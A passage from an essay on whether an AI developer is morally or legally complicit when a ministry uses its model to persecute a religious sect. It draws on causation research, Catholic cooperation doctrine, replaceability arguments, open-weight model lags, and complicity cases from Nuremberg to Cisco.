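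If that result carries over to suppliers, listing the stages between a developer's model and a prison cell does little to excuse the developer. People excuse those at the start of a long causal chain mostly because they assume that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, and a developer that did foresee it loses that excuse. The result may not carry over completely, because Engelmann and Waldmann studied accidents, whereas a persecutor acts on purpose. The research on voluntary acts suggests that people would still shift some responsibility to the persecutor.

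People's causal judgments also depend on who broke a rule. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, described by Summers, 18 participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. Both groups usually take them anyway. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, none are left, and the receptionist can't write down an important message. On a scale from minus 3 to plus 3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and minus 1.2 to the same statement about the assistant, although both had done the same thing. The sample was small, but Summers reports that many other studies have found the same pattern.

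This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure causal distance first and assign blame afterwards. A developer that breaks its own rules to serve a ministry may seem causally closer to the persecution than one that gives identical help within its rules. If that impression of closeness already includes a judgment that the developer misbehaved, a critic can't use it as separate evidence that the developer is to blame.

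Experiments like these can predict how a jury or the public will react, and they can expose hidden assumptions, such as that long causal chains are unforeseeable, but they can't establish that the reactions are right. Summers points out that moving from how ordinary people assign causes to how judges should assign liability requires a moral premise. Hart and Honoré themselves allowed that people who understood their common-sense notions of causation might no longer want to be ruled by them. There is also a practical limit, because the person who drops a cigarette or takes a pen acts once, whereas a developer may serve an account for months and can learn about the harm while still helping.

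### Cooperation in Catholic moral theology

Catholic moral theologians have a much older scheme, whose usual form owes a good deal to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop. It begins with intention. The same assistance is formal cooperation if the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim and material cooperation if not. Formal cooperation in a wrong is never permissible.

The theologians then look at how the help connects to the wrong. Cooperation is immediate if the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself, for instance by holding the victim down, and mediate if the helper only supplies something that the wrongdoer later uses. They generally condemn immediate cooperation whatever the helper's intention, though some make an exception for duress. Mediate material cooperation can be permissible for a good enough reason. The reason has to be stronger when the wrong is graver,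 and when the help is proximate, meaning closely connected with the wrong, rather than remote. A clerk who needs her wages might be justified in ordering stationery for the ministry but not in typing its lists of people to arrest.

In variant A the developer does not know about the persecution, so it can't share the ministry's aim, and its cooperation is therefore material. When the model translates a seized letter, the help is also mediate, because officials have to read the translation and act on it. It is more plausible to call drafting a detention order mediate help as well, because the text has no force until an official adopts it. This case is harder, though, because issuing the order is part of the persecution, so whoever composes it might seem to be taking part in the wrong itself.

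Offering a useful service to millions of honest customers is a substantial good, and it could be a sufficient reason for giving remote help to a few bad ones. But a developer can weigh that good against the harm only if it knows about both, and in variant A it has never faced that choice. A theologian would instead ask whether the developer is to blame for its ignorance.

The scheme is clearly better than a simple appeal to distance because it deals with intention first. A financier who pays for the detentions because he wants the sect destroyed cooperates formally, even from another continent. Anglo-American law has a similar maxim, that no harm is too remote if a person intended it. The scheme's weakness is that "proximate" and "remote" combine the number of steps, the time elapsed and the share of the effect without any rule for weighing them against each other. For an AI developer, the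 answer also depends on which act is being judged, since training the model was remote from the detention order but producing the text of the order was not.

### Design and delivery

By almost any measure, designing a general-purpose model is causally distant from any one misuse of it. Design means training the model, testing it and choosing its safeguards. Much of this happens months before anyone at the ministry types a prompt, and the developer usually has no particular customer in mind. Every later use depends on the free choice of someone the developer has probably never heard of.

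Delivery is different because, when a customer uses a hosted model, the developer's system produces each answer on machines that the developer runs or rents. The clerk's decision to ask for a detention order comes before this contribution, so it is not an intervening choice. Only the official's decision to use the answer comes between the developer's contribution and the harm. The developer of a hosted model is like a company that both builds printing presses and prints posters for customers. It finishes building the press before a customer chooses what to print, but it produces each poster after the customer has chosen.

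An AI developer's delivery of an answer isn't remote just because no employee sees the request or decides to answer it, since a company can carry on an activity by machine. A water company supplies a house at midnight even though none of its staff turned the tap. The absence of an employee does matter a great deal to what the developer knows. The comparison with utilities also counts against treating delivery as proof of blame, because an electric company supplies the secret police in the same way.

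The way a customer gets the model determines which of these contributions the developer makes. If the customer downloads the weights, or the model is sealed inside a government system, the developer can be judged only on the design. If the customer uses a programming interface, the developer also delivers each answer, though another company decides who may ask. Fine-tuning the model for a particular customer brings its design causally closer to its use.

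Variants A and B match on every one of these measures and differ only in that the developer in variant B has found out about the detention cells. If that developer deserves more blame, as most people would probably say, distance can't be the reason.

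## Does it matter that others would have supplied the same help?

In variant B the developer knows about the detention cells, so it can't plead ignorance. It can still argue that it is replaceable, because if it closed the ministry's accounts, the clerks would turn to a competitor or download a free model, and the police would arrest the same people. The developer concludes that its service makes no difference to the sect and therefore that it does the sect no wrong.

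Politicians often defend arms exports by arguing that others would supply the weapons anyway. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, and an allegation that Prince Charles defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by arguing that if Britain didn't sell arms, "someone else will". Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. He replies that it is often wrong because such sales do leave the regime's victims worse off.

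That reply does not settle cases in which the seller is right about the facts. The seller's argument also depends on the moral principle that helping a wrongdoer is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### The chemist's excuse

Bernard Williams gave the best-known test of that principle in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Williams imagines George, a chemist with poor health and small children who is struggling to find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

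If only total consequences count, George should apparently take the job. Williams objected that this leaves out people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. A man who must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that efficient has lost his integrity. Integrity in this sense is hard to attribute to a company, though its engineers have it. Special responsibility applies to a company more easily, because a company is also responsible for its own conduct.

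Jonathan Glover defended the opposite view in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He admits that the excuse that someone else would do it anyway looks terrible in some cases, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen. But he judges acts by their consequences, so he looks for consequences that people who use the excuse overlook. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead. His refusal may change what colleagues think of such work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, which Glover calls a spiral.

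Refusing probably has larger effects when an AI developer does it than when most scientists do. Glover notes that an ordinary person's refusal attracts little attention, but Bertrand Russell's might have mattered a great deal. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and when one publicly turns down a government ministry, its competitors notice.

He concedes that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no harm by accepting the job. *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) summarises his position as the view that an act that genuinely makes no difference isn't wrong. He suspects that people who refuse anyway are protecting their own moral purity in a way that will probably harm others.

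That suspicion has little force against a developer that refuses a persecutor. If a substitute really would do the same work, refusing leaves the sect no worse off, and the developer gives up only the revenue. The inconsequence argument can show that refusing is futile, but it gives the developer no reason to sell. George had a reason to take the job, because he would have slowed the research down. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a similar argument by British politicians, that selling arms to Saudi Arabia puts Britain in a position to limit the unjust harm that the Saudis do. A developer could make the same argument about its safeguards, but it would then be claiming that its supply makes a difference for the better, and it would need evidence of that.

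Glover is stricter about contributions that are merely small. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit must count his fraction of the harm to each villager, which still adds up to a whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a developer can't dismiss ten thousand translated letters on the grounds that each saved a clerk only a few minutes. The example doesn't cover replacement, though, because it has no other bandit waiting to take the place of one who drops out.

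Kutz denies that an accomplice has to cause anything, and *Complicity* (2000) applies this view to the bombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. Kutz holds each crew member accountable for the destruction because each intentionally took part in bringing it about. This reasoning works well for people who join a common project, perhaps including the engineers in variant D, but not for a company that only wants to sell subscriptions.

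The most persuasive objection to the moral principle is that if replaceability excused the developer, it would also excuse the jailers, whom the ministry can replace as easily as its software. Limiting the principle to helpers would not avoid this objection, because the principle was supposed to follow from the idea that an act must make a difference to be wrong, and a replaceable jailer makes no more difference than a replaceable supplier.

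### Why courts rarely ask what would have happened anyway

International criminal tribunals similarly ask whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, adopted the same test in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023). The test concerns the actual combined effect of everything the helper did. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already said in its 2004 *Blaškić* appeal judgment that prosecutors need not prove that the crime depended on the help.

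Courts have good reasons not to acquit a helper just because someone else would have supplied the same help. If they had to, two firms that were each ready to take the other's place would both go free, and suppliers would be safest from conviction where persecutors had the most suppliers to choose from. Judges would also have to decide what a rival would have offered and whether the ministry would have accepted it, using evidence that came mostly from the defendant.

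Help can still count as more substantial when the recipient couldn't easily have got it elsewhere. In the Cisco case, members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that the company had helped to build the surveillance system Chinese authorities used to find them. The Ninth Circuit considered the effect of that help substantial partly because, according to the complaint, China could not build such a system itself at the time. The judges compared this with the case of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, who supplied armed groups in Sierra Leone during an international embargo.

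The ruling doesn't support the reverse argument, that a supplier's help has little effect in a crowded market, because the judges also relied on allegations about how much technology Cisco had provided and how it was used to identify, detain and torture people. They were deciding only whether the case could proceed, so they assumed that the allegations were true. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) then reversed the decision, on the ground that courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law under the statute the plaintiffs had used. The reversal had nothing to do with timing, but the appeals court's reasoning now has force only as a reading of what the tribunals meant by a substantial effect.

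### Counting the people a supplier adds

Timing can affect how much difference a supplier makes. Suppose a supplier's model enables the ministry to identify 100,000 believers in 12 months, at a steady rate. If the supplier refuses, a substitute arrives after 3 months and works at 90 per cent of that rate. With the substitute, the ministry identifies 7,500 people a month for the remaining 9 months, or 67,500 in all. The supplier's marginal effect, the difference between the totals with and without its help, is 32,500 people.

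Each further month of delay adds 7,500 people to the marginal effect:

| Delay before the substitute arrives | People the substitute identifies | Supplier's marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 month | 82,500 | 17,500 |
| 3 months | 67,500 | 32,500 |
| 6 months | 45,000 | 55,000 |
| 12 months | 0 | 100,000 |

So even if someone else would have supplied the same help, supplying it may still leave tens of thousands of people worse off. The table also assumes that a substitute is certain to appear. If there is only an even chance that one appears after 3 months, the expected marginal effect rises from 32,500 to 66,250.

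The result depends on when the count stops. If the sect has 100,000 members and the ministry keeps searching, the substitute finds the last of them early in the seventeenth month, and the marginal effect on the number of people found falls to zero. But if both systems find people in the same order, the first believer stays hidden 3 months longer under the substitute and the last about 4.3 months longer. Across the whole sect, this adds up to roughly 30,000 extra years of life before discovery, and some people would use the time to leave the country.

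Adding up marginal effects also doesn't give the total harm. Suppose two developers could each immediately replace the other and do the job equally well. Whichever one serves the ministry has a marginal effect of zero, even though the ministry identified 100,000 people with that developer's help.

For this reason the marginal figure is a poor measure of what a supplier has done. In the original example, the ministry found all 100,000 people with the supplier's model. A substitute would also have exposed 67,500 of them, but a woman in that group can still complain that this company helped imprison her. The figure is much more useful to a manager deciding whether to refuse, because it estimates how many people a refusal would protect and therefore how much is worth sacrificing.

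### How soon a downloadable model could take over

For AI, the most likely substitute is often a model that anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best of these with publicly available closed models. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, though a ministry couldn't have bought those.

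The gap between open-weight models and the frontier varies with the task and the method of measurement. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for general capability since January 2026. Barry found a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity gap at 4 to 7 months for two slightly earlier models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

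These gaps are the right delay to use in the calculation only for work that the newest closed models have just become able to do. For that work, a gap of 93 days gives a marginal effect of about 33,000 people, and one of 177 days about 54,000. Translating letters, summarising informers' reports and drafting detention orders are not work of that kind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months but finds that both can handle tasks that take less than eight hours. An adequate substitute therefore already exists for such tasks, and the remaining delay is the time the ministry needs to find computers and staff to run it. If that takes a month and the substitute then works just as well, the marginal effect is about 8,300 people.

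The claim that someone else would have helped also assumes that the other supplier would be willing. An arms dealer who makes this claim is predicting another person's choice, but a ministry that has downloaded a model doesn't need a supplier's consent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given. The evaluation didn't cover persecution, but its results make it doubtful that built-in refusals would delay a ministry for long.

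In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging the release of a model's weights by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. They thought there was too little evidence to say how large this risk was for most kinds of misuse. Their findings are now out of date, because the existing tools include far better downloadable models. When developers apply the method one release at a time, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases can add a great deal of risk even though no single one adds much.

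Downloadable models therefore make the factual half of the inconsequence argument stronger for routine office work than it was for the technology in the Cisco case. A developer that closes the ministry's accounts in variant B may protect fewer people than it hopes. In variant D the excuse is weaker, even if we accept its reasoning. The ministry could download a model, but it would have to find engineers able and willing to train it to sort citizens by sect, and Raschka's 93 days don't include the time that would take.

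## What must a supplier know or intend to be an accomplice to atrocity?

In variants B, C and D, the developer wants the ministry's money and knows what the ministry is doing to the sect, but does not want it to happen. Criminal courts have judged suppliers like this since 1946 and still disagree about whether a helper need only know that their act will assist the crime (the knowledge standard) or must also want to assist it (the purpose standard).

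### Two standards for the same helper

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the knowledge standard in 1998, in the case of Anto Furundžija, the commander of a Bosnian Croat police unit. He had interrogated a woman while another man raped her, and the judges convicted him of torture and of aiding and abetting the rape. After reviewing the trials that followed the Second World War, they defined aiding and abetting as practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, given by someone who knows that it assists the crime. The helper need not share the perpetrator's intention or know exactly which crime he has in mind. A supplier meets the knowledge standard if he realises that a customer will probably commit one of several crimes and the customer then commits one of them.

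Discriminatory intent is part of the crime of persecution. On appeal in the *Krnojelac* case in 2003, the tribunal's judges held that an accomplice to persecution must also know that the perpetrators have this intent, though he need not share it. A developer that knew the ministry was jailing people but honestly believed they were tax evaders would not meet that condition.

The Rome Statute uses different wording. Under Article 25(3)(c), a helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, judges at the International Criminal Court read this phrase literally and said that a helper who merely knows that his conduct will assist the offence is not liable under this paragraph. Some lawyers prefer a less strict reading, pointing out that under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they are aware that it will follow in the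 ordinary course of events.

Even on the strict reading, a supplier can have the purpose of helping a crime when her motive is profit. Suppose a sales manager tries to speed up the ministry's arrests because quick arrests will get the contract renewed. Her purpose is quicker arrests, even though she would be just as happy selling to the ministry of agriculture. The purpose standard excuses a supplier who does not care whether the product helps the crime, but it doesn't excuse every supplier motivated by profit.

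Article 25(3)(d) covers people who contribute "in any other way" to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the contributor need not want the crime, only know that the group intends to commit it. The Court used this paragraph in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped arm the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. Officials who carry out orders to imprison believers are plausibly a group with a common purpose, so an executive who was not liable under paragraph (c) in variant B or C might still be liable under (d).

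That could make paragraph (d) very wide. In 2011, in the case of the Rwandan rebel official Callixte Mbarushimana, pre-trial judges worried that it could cover every landlord, grocer, utility provider, janitor and taxpayer who contributes anything to a criminal group. They therefore required a "significant" contribution. On appeal, Judge Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi doubted that this would help, because food or electricity can be essential to an armed group. She thought the real difficulty was "neutral" contributions, which a business makes in the same way for everyone. In her view, judges should examine how a contribution is connected to the crime rather than how large it is. She was right about the problem, because a general-purpose model can be both a large contribution and a neutral one.

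### Poison gas, donations and bank loans

Bruno Tesch was one of the first suppliers convicted of complicity in atrocity, and his case is the most famous. A British military court tried him in Hamburg in March 1946. His firm distributed Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide used against lice, and supplied it to Auschwitz, where the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, murdered prisoners with it. The product had a lawful use, and the camps did have lice, so the case depended on whether Tesch knew about the killing. A former bookkeeper testified to having seen a travel report in which Tesch discussed killing Jews with the gas and offered to train SS men to use it. The court sentenced Tesch to death.

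The court also sentenced Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, although the evidence against him was mostly circumstantial. Weinbacher ran the business while Tesch was travelling, so he had access to the reports and could see what the camps were ordering. But the court acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had told it that knowledge could not make Drosihn guilty unless he could influence or prevent the deliveries. By that reasoning, an engineer who notices the ministry's prompts but has no say over its account is in a much better legal position than a manager who does have a say.

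An American tribunal at Nuremberg reached a different result in 1948 for three directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben. They sat on the supervisory board of Degesch, the company behind Zyklon B. The judges accepted that the SS had received large quantities of the gas and used it for mass murder. They did not think the size of the shipments proved that the directors knew this, because crowded camps with poor sanitation would need a lot of pesticide anyway. Heavy use of a model by an interior ministry is similarly weak evidence that its supplier knows about persecution, since the ministry could be using it for routine paperwork.

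Money has even more uses than pesticide, and the Nuremberg judges did not treat it consistently. The steel magnate Friedrich Flick gave the SS about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year through a circle of businessmen around its leader, Heinrich Himmler. The judges accepted that Flick did not approve of the atrocities, but convicted him because he had knowingly helped to maintain a criminal organisation. They considered it "immaterial" whether the money "was spent on salaries or for lethal gas". His seven-year prison sentence also covered forced labour and plunder.

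Karl Rasche, an executive of the Dresdner Bank, had approved loans to SS enterprises that used slave labour. In 1949 another tribunal considered whether it was a crime to lend money knowing, or having good reason to believe, that it would finance slave labour. The tribunal compared lending money to selling any other commodity and concluded that such a loan might deserve moral condemnation but was hardly a crime. Rasche went to prison for other offences, including plunder.

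The two rulings are difficult to reconcile. Flick gave money and Rasche lent it, but an organisation can buy the same things with a gift as with a loan. Rasche's acquittal would be very useful to a software company if courts followed it, since selling subscriptions is at least as ordinary as lending. But it doesn't establish that an accomplice must want the crime. The judges may have thought that commercial lending was too loosely connected with the forced labour, whatever Rasche knew or wanted. The knowledge standard that the Yugoslav tribunal later drew from the post-war trials also leaves little room for a general business exemption.

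### Pointing out the victims

A person can be an accomplice by supplying only information. Waldemar Klingelhöfer served in one of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union. He said he had been only an interpreter. The Nuremberg judges answered that he had located, evaluated and handed over lists of Communist Party officials, knowing that his colleagues would execute the people on them. They held that this work alone made him an accessory.

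The UN tribunal for Rwanda treated Emmanuel Rukundo, a priest and military chaplain, in much the same way. During the 1994 genocide, he went to a seminary where Tutsi refugees were sheltering and helped soldiers and militiamen identify them. The men took the refugees away and killed them. The trial judges convicted Rukundo of committing genocide himself. In 2010 the appeal judges changed this to aiding and abetting genocide and sentenced him to 23 years.

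In both cases another person freely chose to kill. The identification counted because the killers used it to find their victims. A model that sorts citizens by sect identifies people in a similar way, and in variant D the engineers who train it know its purpose. But they build a tool rather than name anyone, so a prosecutor would have to show that the ministry used its output to find people. In variant A the model may also help identify believers, for instance by summarising an informer's report. But the developer doesn't know this, and neither man's case supports convicting someone who didn't know.

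### Help for an army that is also fighting a war

Klingelhöfer and Rukundo helped people whose task at the time was murder. But a supplier's customer may be a government ministry that also issues driving licences, or an army that also fights lawful battles. Should the supplier be liable for the customer's crimes if most of its help could have gone to lawful work?

Momčilo Perišić was chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff during part of the Bosnian war. His army supplied the Bosnian Serb forces with weapons, ammunition, fuel and officers, and paid the officers' salaries. Those forces besieged Sarajevo and murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2011, trial judges found that Perišić knew the forces were committing crimes, convicted him of aiding and abetting and sentenced him to 27 years. The appeal judges acquitted him in February 2013. They held that when a helper is far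 from the crimes, prosecutors must prove "specific direction", meaning that he aimed the help at the crimes and not at the war effort in general. They reasoned that the Bosnian Serb army was not a criminal organisation as such, and that the supplies were of a kind any army needs.

This rule is very close to the defence that a seller of general-purpose software would like to make, but the tribunal kept it for less than a year. In January 2014 a differently composed appeals bench "unequivocally" rejected it in the case of the Yugoslav politician Nikola Šainović and others. The judges reviewed the earlier decisions and found no requirement of specific direction in customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. The point mattered to Šainović's co-defendant Vladimir Lazarević, a general whose troops had taken part in deporting Kosovo Albanians. Perišić still remained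 acquitted because the tribunal refused to reopen his case.

The Special Court for Sierra Leone had rejected specific direction a few months earlier, when it upheld Charles Taylor's conviction and 50-year sentence. The former Liberian president had given Sierra Leonean rebels arms, ammunition, fighters, money and a safe haven, knowing that they murdered, raped and mutilated civilians. He had also given them satellite phones, which are lawful products with ordinary civilian uses. The judges considered the effect of the help in the circumstances rather than the kind of object supplied, and they counted the phones as assistance because better communications made it easier for the rebels to plan and coordinate their operations.

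That approach is hard on suppliers of multipurpose goods, but the decision is limited in two ways. The judges assessed Taylor's help as a whole, so the decision does not show that satellite phones alone would have had a substantial effect. They also found that terrorising civilians was part of how the rebels waged war, so almost anything that improved their operations improved their ability to commit crimes. The imagined ministry lies somewhere between Taylor's rebels and an ordinary army. Its passport office and its police use the same model, which affects the sect when the police use it to summarise informers' reports on the sect, but not when the passport office uses it for tourists' applications.

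### Chemicals, cement and surveillance in national courts

The international tribunals mostly tried soldiers and politicians. Since then, businesspeople have been more likely to face national courts, whose record is mixed.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses this chemical, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Dutch courts found that van Anraat knew enough about its likely use and convicted him of complicity in war crimes. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of an intention to destroy the Kurds as a group. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009, with a sentence of sixteen and a half years.

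France has gone furthest in applying the knowledge standard to a company. The cement maker Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria while armed groups, including Islamic State, took over the surrounding area. Its subsidiary paid those groups through intermediaries. An appeal court threw out the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, reasoning that Lafarge paid to keep the plant open, not to take part in atrocities. The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, overturned that ruling in its *Decision* (2021). It held that accomplices need only know that the perpetrators are committing or will commit a crime against humanity, and that their own help facilitates it. They need not belong to the criminal organisation, support its plan or approve of its crimes. The same rule applies to companies. The judges argued that a stricter rule would leave many accomplices unpunished,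 although their accumulated acts make such crimes possible.

Lafarge's knowledge was unusually well documented. According to the Court of Cassation, the company received minutes of weekly security meetings on Syria. The minutes for 12 September 2013 noted that it was becoming harder to operate without negotiating, directly or indirectly, with networks that international organisations classed as terrorist. Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary* explains that a company's wish to carry on its business concerns its motive rather than its intent. But the summary also describes the recipient as an organisation with a purely criminal purpose, and few governments fit that description. A French court would probably want more specific evidence of how a model helped the persecution before it applied the same reasoning to the ministry's supplier.

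On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals of a different offence, financing terrorism, according to ECCHR's *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria* (2026). ECCHR is a human-rights group that was a party to the case. The court put the payments to terrorist groups at about €5.6 million. They included more than €800,000 for safe passage and €1.6 million for materials from quarries under Islamic State's control, according to The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria*. Four former Lafarge executives received prison sentences.

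All the defendants appealed on 28 April, according to *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), an analysis by the French business law firm Gide. Gide complains that the court reduced the mental element of the offence to nothing by requiring only that the defendants paid knowing the money would reach terrorists. But the legislature chose to punish something close to that, since prosecutors need not connect such a payment to any particular attack. A charge of complicity, by contrast, must be tied to an actual crime. The complicity investigation was still open when the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) announced the verdict, so no court has yet decided whether Lafarge was an accomplice to crimes against humanity.

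Two other French cases involve surveillance technology, which is closer to what an AI developer sells. Amesys supplied it to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Documents from Gaddafi's security services that emerged in 2016 reportedly showed that the services had used it extensively to track, arrest and torture opponents, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. In 2021, investigating judges charged the company and several executives with complicity in torture. In November 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed the charges against Amesys and its executives, cancelled those against two employees and ordered the investigation to continue, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2022). A charge at this stage means that judges see serious evidence, but it is not a finding of guilt.

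Qosmos was accused of contributing technology to a surveillance system for the Syrian government. It denied the allegations and said it had never had a contract with that government. An investigating judge dismissed the case on 31 December 2020. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qosmos investigation (re Syria)*, there was not enough evidence of a causal link between the equipment, which was defective, and the regime's torture and crimes against humanity. The case therefore failed on causation, regardless of what Qosmos knew. A prosecution in variant B could fail for the same reason if nobody kept records of what the ministry's clerks did with the model's answers.

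### The bank that served Sudan

The French bank BNP Paribas processed dollar transactions for the government of Sudan, in breach of American sanctions, while that government was killing and driving out civilians. In 2014 the bank pleaded guilty to sanctions offences and paid almost $9 billion. In *Kashef v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let Sudanese refugees sue the bank. The ruling notes that the bank admitted in its plea that it knew about the atrocities.

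The refugees sued under ordinary tort law rather than the federal statutes that human-rights lawyers usually relied on. American judges decided that Swiss law governed the claims because the bank's Geneva branch had handled the transactions (Hon, *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, 2026). In October 2025 a jury found the bank liable to three plaintiffs, whose claims served as a test for thousands of others. According to *Historic human rights verdict*, published by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Hausfeld, the jurors accepted that the bank's services were a "natural and adequate cause" of the harm. They awarded $20.75 million in total, and the trial judge let the verdict stand in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict*, 2026).

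The bank has appealed, arguing that Swiss and European law permitted the transactions and that the trial court misread Swiss law. BNP Paribas (2026) says the Swiss and American governments support this position. Human-rights groups filed an opposing brief arguing that financing international crimes is unlawful and punishable in Switzerland. The appeal was still pending when ECCHR announced that brief on 31 August 2026.

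In France, the bank also faces a criminal investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity in Darfur. According to Afriques en Lutte's *Soudan : la BNP a sciemment maintenu ses opérations malgré les embargos*, investigators concluded that it had continued its Sudanese business "en toute connaissance de cause" (in full knowledge of the facts). They gave the most detail about the bank's knowledge of the changing sanctions rules. French complicity law instead requires knowledge of the crimes, which the guilty plea in New York helps to establish.

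### American courts before and after *Cisco*

For several decades, foreign victims who wanted to sue a company for complicity often did so in the United States. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for wrongs that violate international law. The statute doesn't mention accomplices, so judges looked elsewhere for a standard and reached opposite conclusions.

The Second Circuit adopted the purpose standard in 2009, in a suit against Talisman Energy, a Canadian company that had a share in an oil project in southern Sudan. The army attacked civilians around the oilfields. The project's partners had built roads and improved airstrips, which the army also used, and they paid royalties to the government. The judges held that knowing of the abuses was not enough for liability, and they found no evidence that Talisman wanted to help the army commit them. They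 took the standard from an earlier opinion by Judge Robert Katzmann, who had relied on the Rome Statute and on Rasche's acquittal.

Two years later the Fourth Circuit followed in *Aziz v. Alcolac*. Alcolac, an American manufacturer, had sold thiodiglycol that ended up in Iraq, and Kurdish victims of mustard gas sued it. The court upheld the dismissal of their claim because they had alleged no facts showing that Alcolac intended to help Iraq gas anyone. Van Anraat went to prison for selling the same chemical to Iraq, but the evidence against him was different and his judges applied a different legal test.

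Other appeals courts thought knowledge was enough. In 2005 the Eleventh Circuit upheld a $4 million verdict against Armando Fernández Larios, a former Chilean officer who had belonged to a military squad that killed political prisoners in 1973, including the economist Winston Cabello. The plaintiffs could win by showing that he had substantially assisted the killing and had known that his actions would assist it. The Ninth Circuit took the same view in the *Cisco* case in 2023. It relied on the post-war trials and the later tribunals, and treated the Rome Statute's wording as a rule for one court rather than a statement of customary law. The Falun Gong plaintiffs said Cisco had customised its technology for the Chinese security services, and the court held that they had alleged enough to show that Cisco knew its help would contribute to torture and arbitrary detention.

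The Ninth Circuit reads international law more accurately. The Yugoslav, Rwandan and Sierra Leonean courts all applied a knowledge standard when trying to state customary law. The Rome Statute is a negotiated treaty, and even it allows a knowledge standard for people who contribute to a group's crime. The purpose standard does reflect a sensible concern that companies doing ordinary business in a badly governed country will usually know of some abuses there. Courts can address that concern by requiring that the company's help have a substantial effect on the crime and that the company know its own help assists the crime.

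Cisco asked the U.S. Supreme Court to settle the question. The case raised three issues: whether victims could sue accomplices under the Alien Tort Statute, whether knowledge alone would be enough if they could, and whether they could sue accomplices under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. On 23 June 2026 the Court answered no to the first and third. That made the second irrelevant to the case, and the majority did not discuss it.

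On the Alien Tort Statute, the justices went further than they needed to. In 2004 the Court had said that judges might recognise new claims under the statute in a few cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, ruled that out. She reasoned that only Congress may create such claims, and that lawsuits about foreign atrocities always risk interfering with foreign policy. Claims remain only for three offences that eighteenth-century lawyers already recognised: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. None of these will help a persecuted religious minority, and nobody can be sued under the statute for assisting a violation that it does not cover.

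One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the torture statute, which allows claims against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The U.S. Supreme Court took this verb to mean causing the victim to undergo torture. An accomplice may be one or more steps removed from the torturer, and Congress had not mentioned accomplices in the statute. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, only Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on this point, while three justices dissented on the Alien Tort Statute.

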